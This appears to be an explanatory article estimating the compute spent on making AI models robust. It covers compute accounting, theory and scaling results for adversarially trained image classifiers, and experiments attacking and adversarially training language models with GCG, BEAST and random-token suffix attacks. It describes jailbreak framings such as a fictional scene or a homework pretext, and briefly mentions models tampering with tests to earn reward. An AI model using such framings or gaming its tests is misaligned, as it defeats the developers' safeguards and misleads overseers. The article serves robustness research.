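# How much of an AI model's training compute should go to making it robust

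## What counts as compute spent on robustness

Robustness is the degree to which an AI model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. A chatbot is not robust if it refuses a direct request for bomb-making instructions but supplies them when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. Developers can make such failures rarer with more training, but this takes more compute, the amount of calculation a job requires. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, or in chip-hours, the number of chips times the hours they run. Chips being used to harden a model against attack are not available to make it more capable, so developers have to divide them between the two uses. Any figure for robustness's share depends on which work counts as robustness and which total it is divided by.

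### Training a model and attacking it

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. For example, given "The capital of France is", it learns to put a high probability on "Paris". After pretraining, the model continues text fluently but doesn't consistently answer questions, let alone refuse any.

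Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples, such as several thousand well-written answers to medical questions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, says post-training can, for example, improve a model's reasoning or keep it from responding to users in malicious ways. Safety fine-tuning is the part meant to prevent malicious responses. A developer might train the model on thousands of requests for malware, each paired with a refusal.

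A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do something it was trained to refuse. For example, a user might get working malware by telling the model it is homework for a security course. Red teaming is the deliberate search for such inputs. Red teamers may be people, such as biologists paid by a developer to spend a week trying to get dangerous advice out of a model, or other models that write and revise thousands of prompts.

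In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that make the current model fail, trains the model to respond to them properly, then searches again, because the updated model has different weak points. If the homework story works in one round, the developer adds a few hundred malware requests with homework stories to the next round of training, then searches for other disguises. Ordinary safety fine-tuning can use a fixed list of requests written beforehand, but adversarial training needs new attacks on the current model, and finding them takes compute.

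Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked requests, on which the model fails. The two rates can differ widely. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of ten harmful requests and succeeds exactly once on five of them, the rate is 0.5% per attempt and 50% per request.

### Estimating the cost

Most estimates of a language model's compute rely on two rules of thumb. Both use the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that text is split into).

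- One forward pass, which means running the model over a text once: about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP.
- Training: about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP.

The 2 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change to reduce the error. It takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the 2 becomes 6. The rules leave out some extra computation on very long texts. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

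A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens of text, takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶ FLOP, to pretrain. Running one attack on the finished model takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP if the prompt and reply total 1,000 tokens, and training on that exchange once takes three times as much. Most attacks fail, however. If it takes 100 attempts to find one that succeeds, the search uses 10¹⁷ FLOP per useful example. That is about 97% of the combined compute for search and training, not counting the model that writes the attacks or the one that grades the replies. Defence compute, the compute a developer spends to make a model robust, therefore has to include the search as well as the training.

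Chip-hours and FLOP can also give different answers, because chips run below their rated speed, and further below it in some jobs than in others. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP to dollars by dividing by the speed the chips reach and multiplying by the hourly rental price. They assume that pretraining reaches 15 to 35% of the rated speed and that reinforcement learning reaches much less, since it spends much of its time generating text. With their figure for the speed of Nvidia's H800 chip and a price of $2 an hour, the invented pretraining run costs about $225 million at 25% of the rated speed. Safety training by reinforcement learning with a hundredth of the FLOP costs about $11 million at 5% of the rated speed. The safety training is therefore 1% of the pretraining run in FLOP but 5% in money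 or chip-hours.

### Four totals

A safety share is compute spent on safety divided by some total, so it is meaningful only when the total is specified. At least four totals are in use. The table applies each one to a hypothetical developer that spends 10²⁴ FLOP on safety training for a model with a pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP. In this example, post-training of all kinds, including safety training, uses a quarter as much compute as the pretraining run. The pretraining run uses a tenth of the developer's R&D compute, and R&D uses half of all its compute.

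| Total | What it includes | Size in the invented example (FLOP) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | The one run that produces the base model | 10²⁶ | 1% |
| All training of one model | Pretraining and post-training | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 0.8% |
| R&D compute | Final runs, experiments, data generation, models that never appear | 10²⁷ | 0.1% |
| All compute | R&D and customer service | 2 × 10²⁷ | 0.05% |

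The safety training is the same in every row, but the largest share is twenty times the smallest. The share falls between the second row and the third partly because R&D compute includes the experiments behind a model's capabilities, while the 10²⁴ FLOP cover only the final safety training, not the trial runs before it. If this developer spent nine FLOP on safety experiments for every one on the final safety training, the total for safety would be 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1% of R&D compute again. A share of R&D compute is therefore a fair measure only if the numerator includes safety experiments.

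The ratios in the example are close to what outsiders have estimated for real companies. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs come to 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. These final runs include post-training, so the percentages compare the second total in the table with the third.

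Three companies are a small sample, and the margins of error are wide. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the estimate for MiniMax's final runs, and without the Hailuo family the company's final-run share drops to about 12%. The percentages are also shares of spending. Final runs probably take a larger share of R&D compute measured in FLOP, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, with failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

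R&D's share of total compute varies more from company to company. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference (running finished models for users), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and R&D had a larger share the year before. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts R&D at about $8 billion of a reported $16.3 billion cloud bill in 2025. The 2024 bill was $6.8 billion, which would make that year's final training runs about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending.

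Anthropic spends a larger share of its compute budget on R&D. Epoch AI puts its 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, about a 60/40 split, but calls the figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of the company's accounts. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives newer and firmer figures. It reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. The third and fourth totals are almost equal at Z.ai, which spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025. At OpenAI, switching from one to the other halves any safety share.

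It can be unclear what even a named total, such as a company's "all compute", includes. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls, and Epoch AI estimates that this compute may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Anthropic pays for the chips on which Amazon and Google serve its models, so its total includes the equivalent compute. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that also use AI chips to rank advertisements and posts, and Google also rents many out. Epoch AI's central estimate is that DeepMind uses 46% of Google's working AI chips, with a plausible range from about a third to two thirds. "All compute" at Google could therefore mean DeepMind's share or the whole company's total, which is about twice as large.

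Outsiders now know little about the compute used in the final pretraining runs of leading models, although this looks like the most definite of the four totals. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on the training compute of closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. Company-wide totals are better documented, partly through stock-market filings, but they change quickly. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a company growing at that rate held its safety spending constant, its safety share would fall by three quarters in a year, so a safety share needs a date as well as a total.

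### Robustness spending and safety spending

Most figures that companies publish cover safety, which is broader than robustness. Safety work can include research on how models represent information internally, tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and monitoring of a company's own AI agents for misbehaviour that no outsider provoked. This work may all be worthwhile, but little of it makes a model harder to jailbreak.

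EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026. That figure covers all safety work, and robustness could be any fraction of it. OpenAI's "roughly 20 percent" is an even less suitable measure of robustness compute, because it compares the compute used for monitoring with the inference compute being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute that covers. An earlier 20% figure from OpenAI referred to compute it promised its Superalignment research team but never provided, as Fortune (2024) reported.

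Defence compute in the narrower sense covers searching for attacks, training on the attacks found, testing whether the training worked, and running the experiments used to develop the method. It also covers safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs for misuse. Training a classifier counts as R&D, but running one on customers' conversations is part of serving those customers, so that compute counts only when the share is measured against all compute, not against any of the smaller totals. Human red teaming adds little to defence compute, because a specialist who spends a week looking for jailbreaks by hand earns substantial wages but uses almost no compute. A developer that relies on human red teamers will therefore report a lower share than one that automates the search, regardless of which has the more robust model.

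Some training makes a model both more robust and more useful, so its compute is hard to assign to either purpose. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever its reward signal scores highly, including things the developer did not want. If the signal for a programming task checks only that the tests pass, a model can learn to tamper with the tests. A signal that also catches tampering makes the model more trustworthy and better at programming in the same run. Similarly, a refusal grader that can tell a chemistry student's question from a poisoner's helps the model resist disguised requests and also stops it from turning students away, which customers notice.

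How a developer classifies such work can affect its safety share more than everything else it counts. If the invented developer also spends 10²⁵ FLOP on better reward signals, counting all of it as safety raises the developer's safety compute from 1% to 11% of the pretraining run, while counting it all as capability leaves the figure at 1%. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count it as capability, because they classify any compute with a positive effect on capabilities that way. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect classification. A narrower test for robustness is to count only the compute the developer would have saved if nobody ever attacked the model. This includes almost all of the search for jailbreaks. It excludes most of the work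 on reward signals, since the developer wants a model that solves the task whether or not anyone is trying to break it.

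## Theory and scaling experiments on image classifiers

Most of what researchers know about what it takes to make a model robust comes from image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker alters the pixels slightly, so that a person still sees a cat but the model labels it "truck". The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, and lets the attacker shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after these changes.

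### The min-max objective and its cost

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ is the model's parameters. S is the set of permitted changes δ to the image, and the loss L rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the loss largest (the inner maximum), and the developer looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss small (the outer minimum).

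Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent. The computer calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel (the gradient), moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats this K times. To check how close this comes to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different altered images but at nearly the same loss. An attacker who relies on gradients is therefore unlikely to find an altered image with a much higher loss, although isolated ones could exist.

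Their CIFAR-10 model, trained against a seven-step attack, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a stronger twenty-step attack. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training. The loss of about eight points is a safety tax, the extra cost or lost capability that a safety measure imposes. Small networks that could learn to classify unaltered images gave the same answer for every image when trained against the multi-step attack.

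The attack also adds compute to every training step. An ordinary step runs the model forward and backward once to update its parameters. A K-step attack needs K more forward and backward passes before each update, so adversarial training takes roughly K + 1 times as much compute, as *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out. For a seven-step attack, that is a factor of eight. In the paper's comparison, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with a seven-step attack took 5,418, about seven times as long.

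The rule slightly overstates the compute needed, because an attack step needs gradients only for the image, not for the parameters. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the compute for training with a ten-step attack in units of one forward pass. An ordinary training step takes 3 units. Each attack step takes 2, so ten take 20. Running the unaltered image, which the attack uses as a reference, takes 1 more, and updating the model on both versions of the image takes 6. The total is 27 units, which is nine times the compute of an ordinary step, compared with eleven times under the rule. Defence therefore accounts for 24 of the 27 units, or 89% of the training compute.

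### Cheaper attacks and how they fail

Shafahi and colleagues removed nearly all of the extra computation in adversarial training by using the same backward pass to compute both the parameter update and the gradient for the image. Their "free" method changes the parameters and the image together, repeats each batch of images m times in a row so that the attack can build up, and makes m times fewer passes through the data to compensate. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes. The model's accuracy under a twenty-step attack was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for seven-step training. On unaltered images it was 86.0%, compared with 87.3%. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs, the method took two days on four graphics processors. Earlier teams had used 53 and 128 processors for adversarial training on the same collection.

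The method is "free" only in terms of compute. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.5% at m = 2 to 83.9% at m = 10, so a developer who uses it to gain more robustness gets a less capable model.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that training against a one-step attack, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak, works if the attack starts at a random point within the permitted range instead of at the original image. Each pass through the data then takes about as much compute as two ordinary passes. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 45% accuracy under attack after six minutes of training on a single graphics processor. The original seven-step procedure took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware.

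Most of that speed-up came from the faster learning schedule and lower-precision arithmetic that Wong and colleagues also used. With these improvements, seven-step training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack accounts for a factor of about 2.8. The stronger attack still had some value in longer runs, where seven-step training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes and the one-step method reached 46.1% in 12 minutes.

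The table gives the compute for the same number of training steps and the share that goes to defence.

| Training method | Compute relative to ordinary training | Defence share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step attack, as Bartoldson and colleagues count it | 9 times | 89% |
| Seven-step attack, by the K + 1 rule | 8 times | 88% |
| One-step "fast" training | 2 times | 50% |
| "Free" training | About the same | Close to 0% |

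The fast method can fail suddenly. In what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under a multi-step attack drops to zero while accuracy on unaltered images stays high. This happened when they started the search at the original image and when they made the single step too large. Both models scored 0.00% under attack and about 85% or 86% on unaltered images. A developer who tested only with the one-step attack would miss the failure. Stopping training at the first sign of collapse gave about 40% accuracy under attack but only 71% on unaltered images.

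In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace the collapse to training on attacks of a single fixed size. After collapsing, a model trained on one-step changes of 8/255 still resisted changes of 6/255 but failed on much smaller ones of 2/255. It had learned to resist particular points along the attack's path rather than the region around the image. To prevent this, they vary the step size, using gradients that training already computes. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, their model kept 35.5% accuracy under attack, while two earlier one-step methods kept 1.9% each. The advantage was small on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, where their model kept 18.6% and the better of the two earlier methods kept 17.2%.

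They also searched for settings that would make the earlier methods work on PathMNIST, and found none that did so without large losses on other datasets. A one-step method doubles the compute of the final training run, and that figure does not include the many runs such a search takes.

### Why robust models may need more data

A model can be robust on its training images and still fail on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) report an example in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their adversarially trained network classified the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on the test images was about 87% without attacks and only 47% with them. This suggested a shortage of data, and they proved that such a shortage exists in a simple mathematical setting.

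The setting has two classes of points in d dimensions, each forming a round Gaussian cloud. The centres are θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, so a typical coordinate of θ is about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate is larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough to build a classifier with at most 1% error, because the classifier can add up weak evidence from all d coordinates. But if an attacker may shift every coordinate by a small constant ε, a developer needs on the order of ε²√d examples. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm does little better than guessing.

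The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and sums the results, and the correct class wins by a margin of about d. With one training example, each weight is mostly noise of size d^(1/4). An attacker who shifts each of the d coordinates by ε against its weight gains about ε × d × d^(1/4), which exceeds the margin when d is large. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the attacker's gain falls below the margin once n passes roughly ε²√d.

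In this setting, quadrupling the number of dimensions doubles the data needed. If a developer runs each example through the model the same number of times, training compute rises in proportion to the data, and the attack multiplies it further. The lower bound on data holds even with unlimited compute, so training longer cannot make up for having too few examples.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the data, though. In Schmidt and colleagues' second example, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, with some random flips. Ordinary learning again takes one training example, and classifiers that only add up weighted coordinates again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes any small shift, so it needs no more data than ordinary learning. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is close to this case because most of its pixels are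 nearly black or nearly white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for robust training on it. Robustness can therefore take almost no extra data when the attack has a simple structure that a step like rounding can remove, but no such step is available for natural photographs.

### Why robust models may need more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar result about model size. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most a model's output can change per unit of change in its input, so a smaller constant means a smoother, more robust model. They showed that if a model with p parameters fits n training points in d dimensions more closely than the label noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors and noise terms. Fitting the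 points smoothly therefore takes about n × d parameters, compared with roughly n to fit them at all.

The theorem has three main assumptions: the labels contain some noise; the model's parameters stay within reasonable bounds, and its output changes smoothly with them; and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function of the inputs is close to its average for nearly all of them, as happens with high-dimensional Gaussian data.

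The proof relies mainly on isoperimetry, which makes a smooth function nearly constant across most inputs. Such a function is very unlikely to match random labels. For n points in d dimensions, the chance is at most about exp(−nd/L²), where L is the Lipschitz constant. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) meaningfully different functions. One of these is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², so a small L requires a large p. Bubeck and Sellke also construct a smooth function that fits the data with n(d + 1) parameters, so the bound is close to the best possible.

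For a network that uses each parameter once per example, a pass through the data takes compute proportional to p × n, so raising p from n to n × d multiplies the compute for each pass by d. Bubeck and Sellke speculate that a robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Their estimate uses a version of ImageNet with 14 million images and a guess that the images' effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 values in each image. The robust ImageNet models of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters.

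That estimate depends on a guessed dimension and on constants that the theorem doesn't specify. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves a version with explicit constants, but they are too loose to yield a parameter count. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is, up to technical factors, √(nd/p) times a number no larger than 1/512. With n × d parameters, the bound is therefore at most about 1/512, which is too low to rule out anything of practical interest. The theorem shows how the required model size grows, but not the size at which robustness begins. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves similar lower bounds for data without isoperimetry.

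Bubeck and Sellke also note that a developer could avoid the law by stopping training before the model fits the noise. Having n × d parameters doesn't by itself guarantee a smooth model, since training still has to find the smooth solution among many others.

### How far scaling goes

Both theories predict that robust training needs more of everything, but not how much an extra unit of compute improves accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with more than 200 training runs totalling over 10²² FLOP. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images. Because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, they produced the rest with image generators of varying quality, and the networks trained on nearly every image just once. All the runs used the ten-step attack.

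They fitted the results with a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and of the dataset:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The fitted values of α and β are 0.24 and 0.23. E is 0.48 for perfect synthetic images and higher for worse ones, which also change B.

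Adversarial training of these networks takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOP, compared with 6 × N × D for training a language model. It needs 27 forward passes, and each takes about 290 FLOP per parameter because the networks apply each parameter at many positions in the image. The attack accounts for only a factor of nine in the difference from a language model, and this reuse of parameters accounts for the rest.

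With good synthetic data, the formula predicts the lowest loss for a given compute budget when model size and dataset size each grow roughly with the square root of compute. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters, too many for its budget. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same training compute on a model with 79 million parameters and gave it more data. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, about a percentage point better than the older model. Because it is smaller, it also takes less than a third as many FLOP to run. Bartoldson and colleagues could also match the old record with 20% fewer training FLOP.

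Their best model had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record in 2024, and 93.68% on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model scores 44% under AutoAttack. The 2024 model has only about one parameter per distinct image, far fewer than n × d. This doesn't contradict Bubeck and Sellke, because a model trained on most images only once or twice has little chance to memorise noisy labels.

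Further progress seems to require far more compute. The fitted exponents imply that the part of the loss above E falls by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute, so halving it takes about 370 times as much. Even with unlimited compute, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with perfect synthetic data and near 84% with the best generators in the study. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips. That is 10,000 times the compute of the hypothetical 10²⁶ FLOP language model, and the task is only to sort tiny pictures into ten categories.

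To find out why accuracy levels off, three members of the research team classified each of the 2,629 altered test images that their best model got wrong. Assuming people would have classified all the other images correctly, average human accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Based on these answers and those of OpenAI's GPT-4, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had changed them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Some showed no clear object, and others looked like a different animal. Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

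At least part of the apparent ceiling therefore comes from invalid images in the test, and compute spent on them would be wasted. The close match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because one comes from extrapolating the formula many orders of magnitude beyond the largest run and the other comes from only three viewers, who already knew the dataset.

### Compute without better data

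Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) reached an even less encouraging estimate in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with different sizes, attack strengths, training lengths and loss functions, some with a million synthetic images and some with none. They took the best model at each level of compute and fitted accuracy under attack as a constant times FLOP^0.01. Under this fit, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, for example raising it from 60% to 61.4%.

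The two studies' results are closer than they seem. For a model with 74% accuracy and a ceiling of 84%, the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a gain of two or three points from ten times the compute. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from data, since Debenedetti and colleagues had at most a million synthetic images. They too found that accuracy rose faster with compute when they used the extra images.

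Their results also have weaknesses. They could not fully reproduce an earlier result, getting 59.92% accuracy with the same settings instead of the published 63.58%. They trained only one model per setting, so they have no measure of random variation. The failed reproduction also suggests that a developer who copies a published recipe may have to pay for extra runs to get the published robustness.

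Ordinary training can also provide some robustness. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks did not use the models' gradients, and the changes they made to an image could be any size. They included coloured geometric patterns laid over a photograph, pasted objects, noise and changes of artistic style. The attack success rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

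The two slopes overlap, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the attacked images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data only came close to it. These percentages are not comparable with AutoAttack scores, which measure resistance to changes computed to defeat the model being tested. Ordinary training gives almost no protection against such changes. Shafahi and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model scored 95% on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

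### What carries over to language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) studies the same question for text, and cites the image results as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution. The general pattern may well hold for text too, with robustness taking extra compute, the attack search using most of it, and poor data limiting how much the rest can help. The specific percentages are much less likely to carry over.

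Image researchers usually attack the model at every step of training, so the multiplier applies to the whole run. A language-model developer can pretrain normally and add adversarial training afterwards. For the hypothetical model with 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and 10²⁴ FLOP of safety training, multiplying pretraining compute by nine would add 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying only the safety training by nine would add 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 8% of the pretraining run. The image experiments can't show whether adversarial training this late can make a model equally robust.

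Attacks on images also take unusually little compute because they can use gradients. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, so a handful of small gradient steps leads to a damaging change. Words have no in-between values, so an attacker often has to write and try many complete prompts. A search that takes 100 attempts per useful example uses far more compute than ten gradient steps.

Finally, the developer of an image classifier knows in advance which attacks are permitted and trains against the same set that the testers use. Even in vision, robustness may not extend to attacks outside that set. When Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned models on photographs covered with geometric patterns, the models learned to cope with new shapes but not with new colours. A jailbreak, by contrast, can be any text, including a story, a translation or a long conversation, and no limit like 8/255 defines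 which attacks a model has to withstand.

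## Adversarial training of language models against growing attack compute

As chips get cheaper, attackers can afford longer searches each year, and developers have to decide how much more to spend on defence. The most detailed measurements for language models come from FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety group. In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked and adversarially trained models of very different sizes and measured how much compute the attacks and the training used. In 2025 they added a second family of models, a third attack and a text-generation task, and renamed the paper *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

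### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the experiments use Pythia, a family of open models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so size is nearly the only difference between them. The researchers replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. The resulting classifiers have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers also used models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family.

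There are six classification tasks:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful and Harmless (two tasks): which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful, or more harmless?
- PasswordMatch: are these two strings the same?
- WordLength: is the first word longer than the second?

In the seventh task, StrongREJECT, a Qwen2.5 chat model receives harmful requests that it should refuse, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether it answered. Classification needs no judge because the label is either right or wrong. Even the smallest Pythia model can do most of the tasks. In every task, the attack success rate counts only examples that the model got right before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

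All three attacks add a short string to the prompt. The string is usually gibberish, such as ten unrelated words after an ordinary email. RandomToken tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to shortlist promising changes to the string, keeps the best one and repeats. BEAST builds the string one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates. GCG is the strongest, but it needs access to the model's parameters, which users of a closed chatbot don't have.

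### Size without adversarial training

Larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, a ten-step GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, the model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers resisted attack somewhat better on Harmless but not on Spam.

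The Harmless and Helpful tasks are weak evidence either way. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on them, and the Pythia models reached only about 60 to 70% before any attack. Low-confidence answers are easy to change, and the researchers used only two steps of GCG on these tasks to keep the attack success rate below 100%.

On StrongREJECT, each Qwen2.5 model was more robust than the next smaller one. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* attributes this to the chat models' earlier safety training, because the curve resembles those of classifiers after a few rounds of adversarial training. More recent work on chat models has not found that size reliably improves robustness. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and finds that size does not predict robustness. *Risk Under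 Pressure* (2026) finds that larger models take more compute to attack but do not necessarily resist jailbreaks better.

Even where increasing model size improves robustness, it takes a lot of compute. The largest Pythia model took about 1,500 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, and on IMDB the attack success rate fell from 99% for the smallest to 15% for the largest. Adversarial training that used less than 2% of pretraining compute lowered the rate from 95% to 2%, against a GCG attack with many more steps.

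### How success grows with attack compute

Attack compute had a much more regular effect than model size. The results roughly follow this relation:

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c × κ^s

Here ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the attack compute per example. The left side is the odds of success, and c and s are constants fitted for each model and task. If s were 0.5, quadrupling the attack compute would double the odds. That would raise a 1% success rate to about 2%, or a 90% success rate to about 95%.

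Under this relation, an attack has some chance of success at any compute budget. A 1% success rate reported by a developer therefore depends on the attacker's budget as much as on the model, and an attacker with more compute will succeed more often. In the long run, the exponent s matters more than the success rate at any one budget. It was usually smaller for larger models, so attackers gained less from each doubling of compute, but this pattern was absent or reversed for some combinations of task and attack.

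### The training loop

For adversarial training, Howe and colleagues started from classifiers that already performed their task and repeated four steps:

1. Attack 200 examples from the training set.
2. Add the results to a growing pool of attacked examples.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples, at most 800 of them from the pool and the rest unaltered. Once the pool is large enough, favour recent attacks and those that fool the model most.
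4. Save the model for testing and start the next round.

The unaltered examples keep the model from forgetting its original task. Accuracy without attacks usually stayed the same or improved, whereas Mądry and colleagues' image classifier lost eight points.

A fixed attack would soon stop working against the improving model, so the attack grew from 8 GCG steps in the first rounds to 64 in the last. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which kept total compute similar across model sizes.

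Five rounds of adversarial training made attacks much less successful. On Spam, a 12-step attack succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the original models. After five rounds, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model, and at most 1% of the time against the three largest. The success rate of a 128-step attack fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more FLOP in total, because the compute per round grows in proportion to model size. Suppose a model ten times larger needs a third as many rounds. Its adversarial training then takes about 3.3 times as many FLOP, while pretraining on the same data takes ten times as many. As a share of pretraining compute, adversarial training is therefore a third of what it was for the smaller model.

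The larger models may have learned faster partly because the training schedule gave them stronger attacks in the early rounds. After five rounds, the largest models had trained on attacks of up to 64 steps, but the smallest had reached only about 13 steps, because their attacks grew stronger over 60 rounds instead of five.

### Protection against other attacks

Developers can't know which attacks their models will face, so the researchers also tested each model against attacks that it had not trained on.

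| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Models of every size improved |
| GCG | BEAST | Models of every size improved, with no sign of levelling off |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string 90% of the way through the prompt | Larger models kept most of their robustness; some small ones stopped improving |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | No size improved reliably |
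| RandomToken | GCG | Small models improved from above 95% success to below 75%; larger ones gained less |

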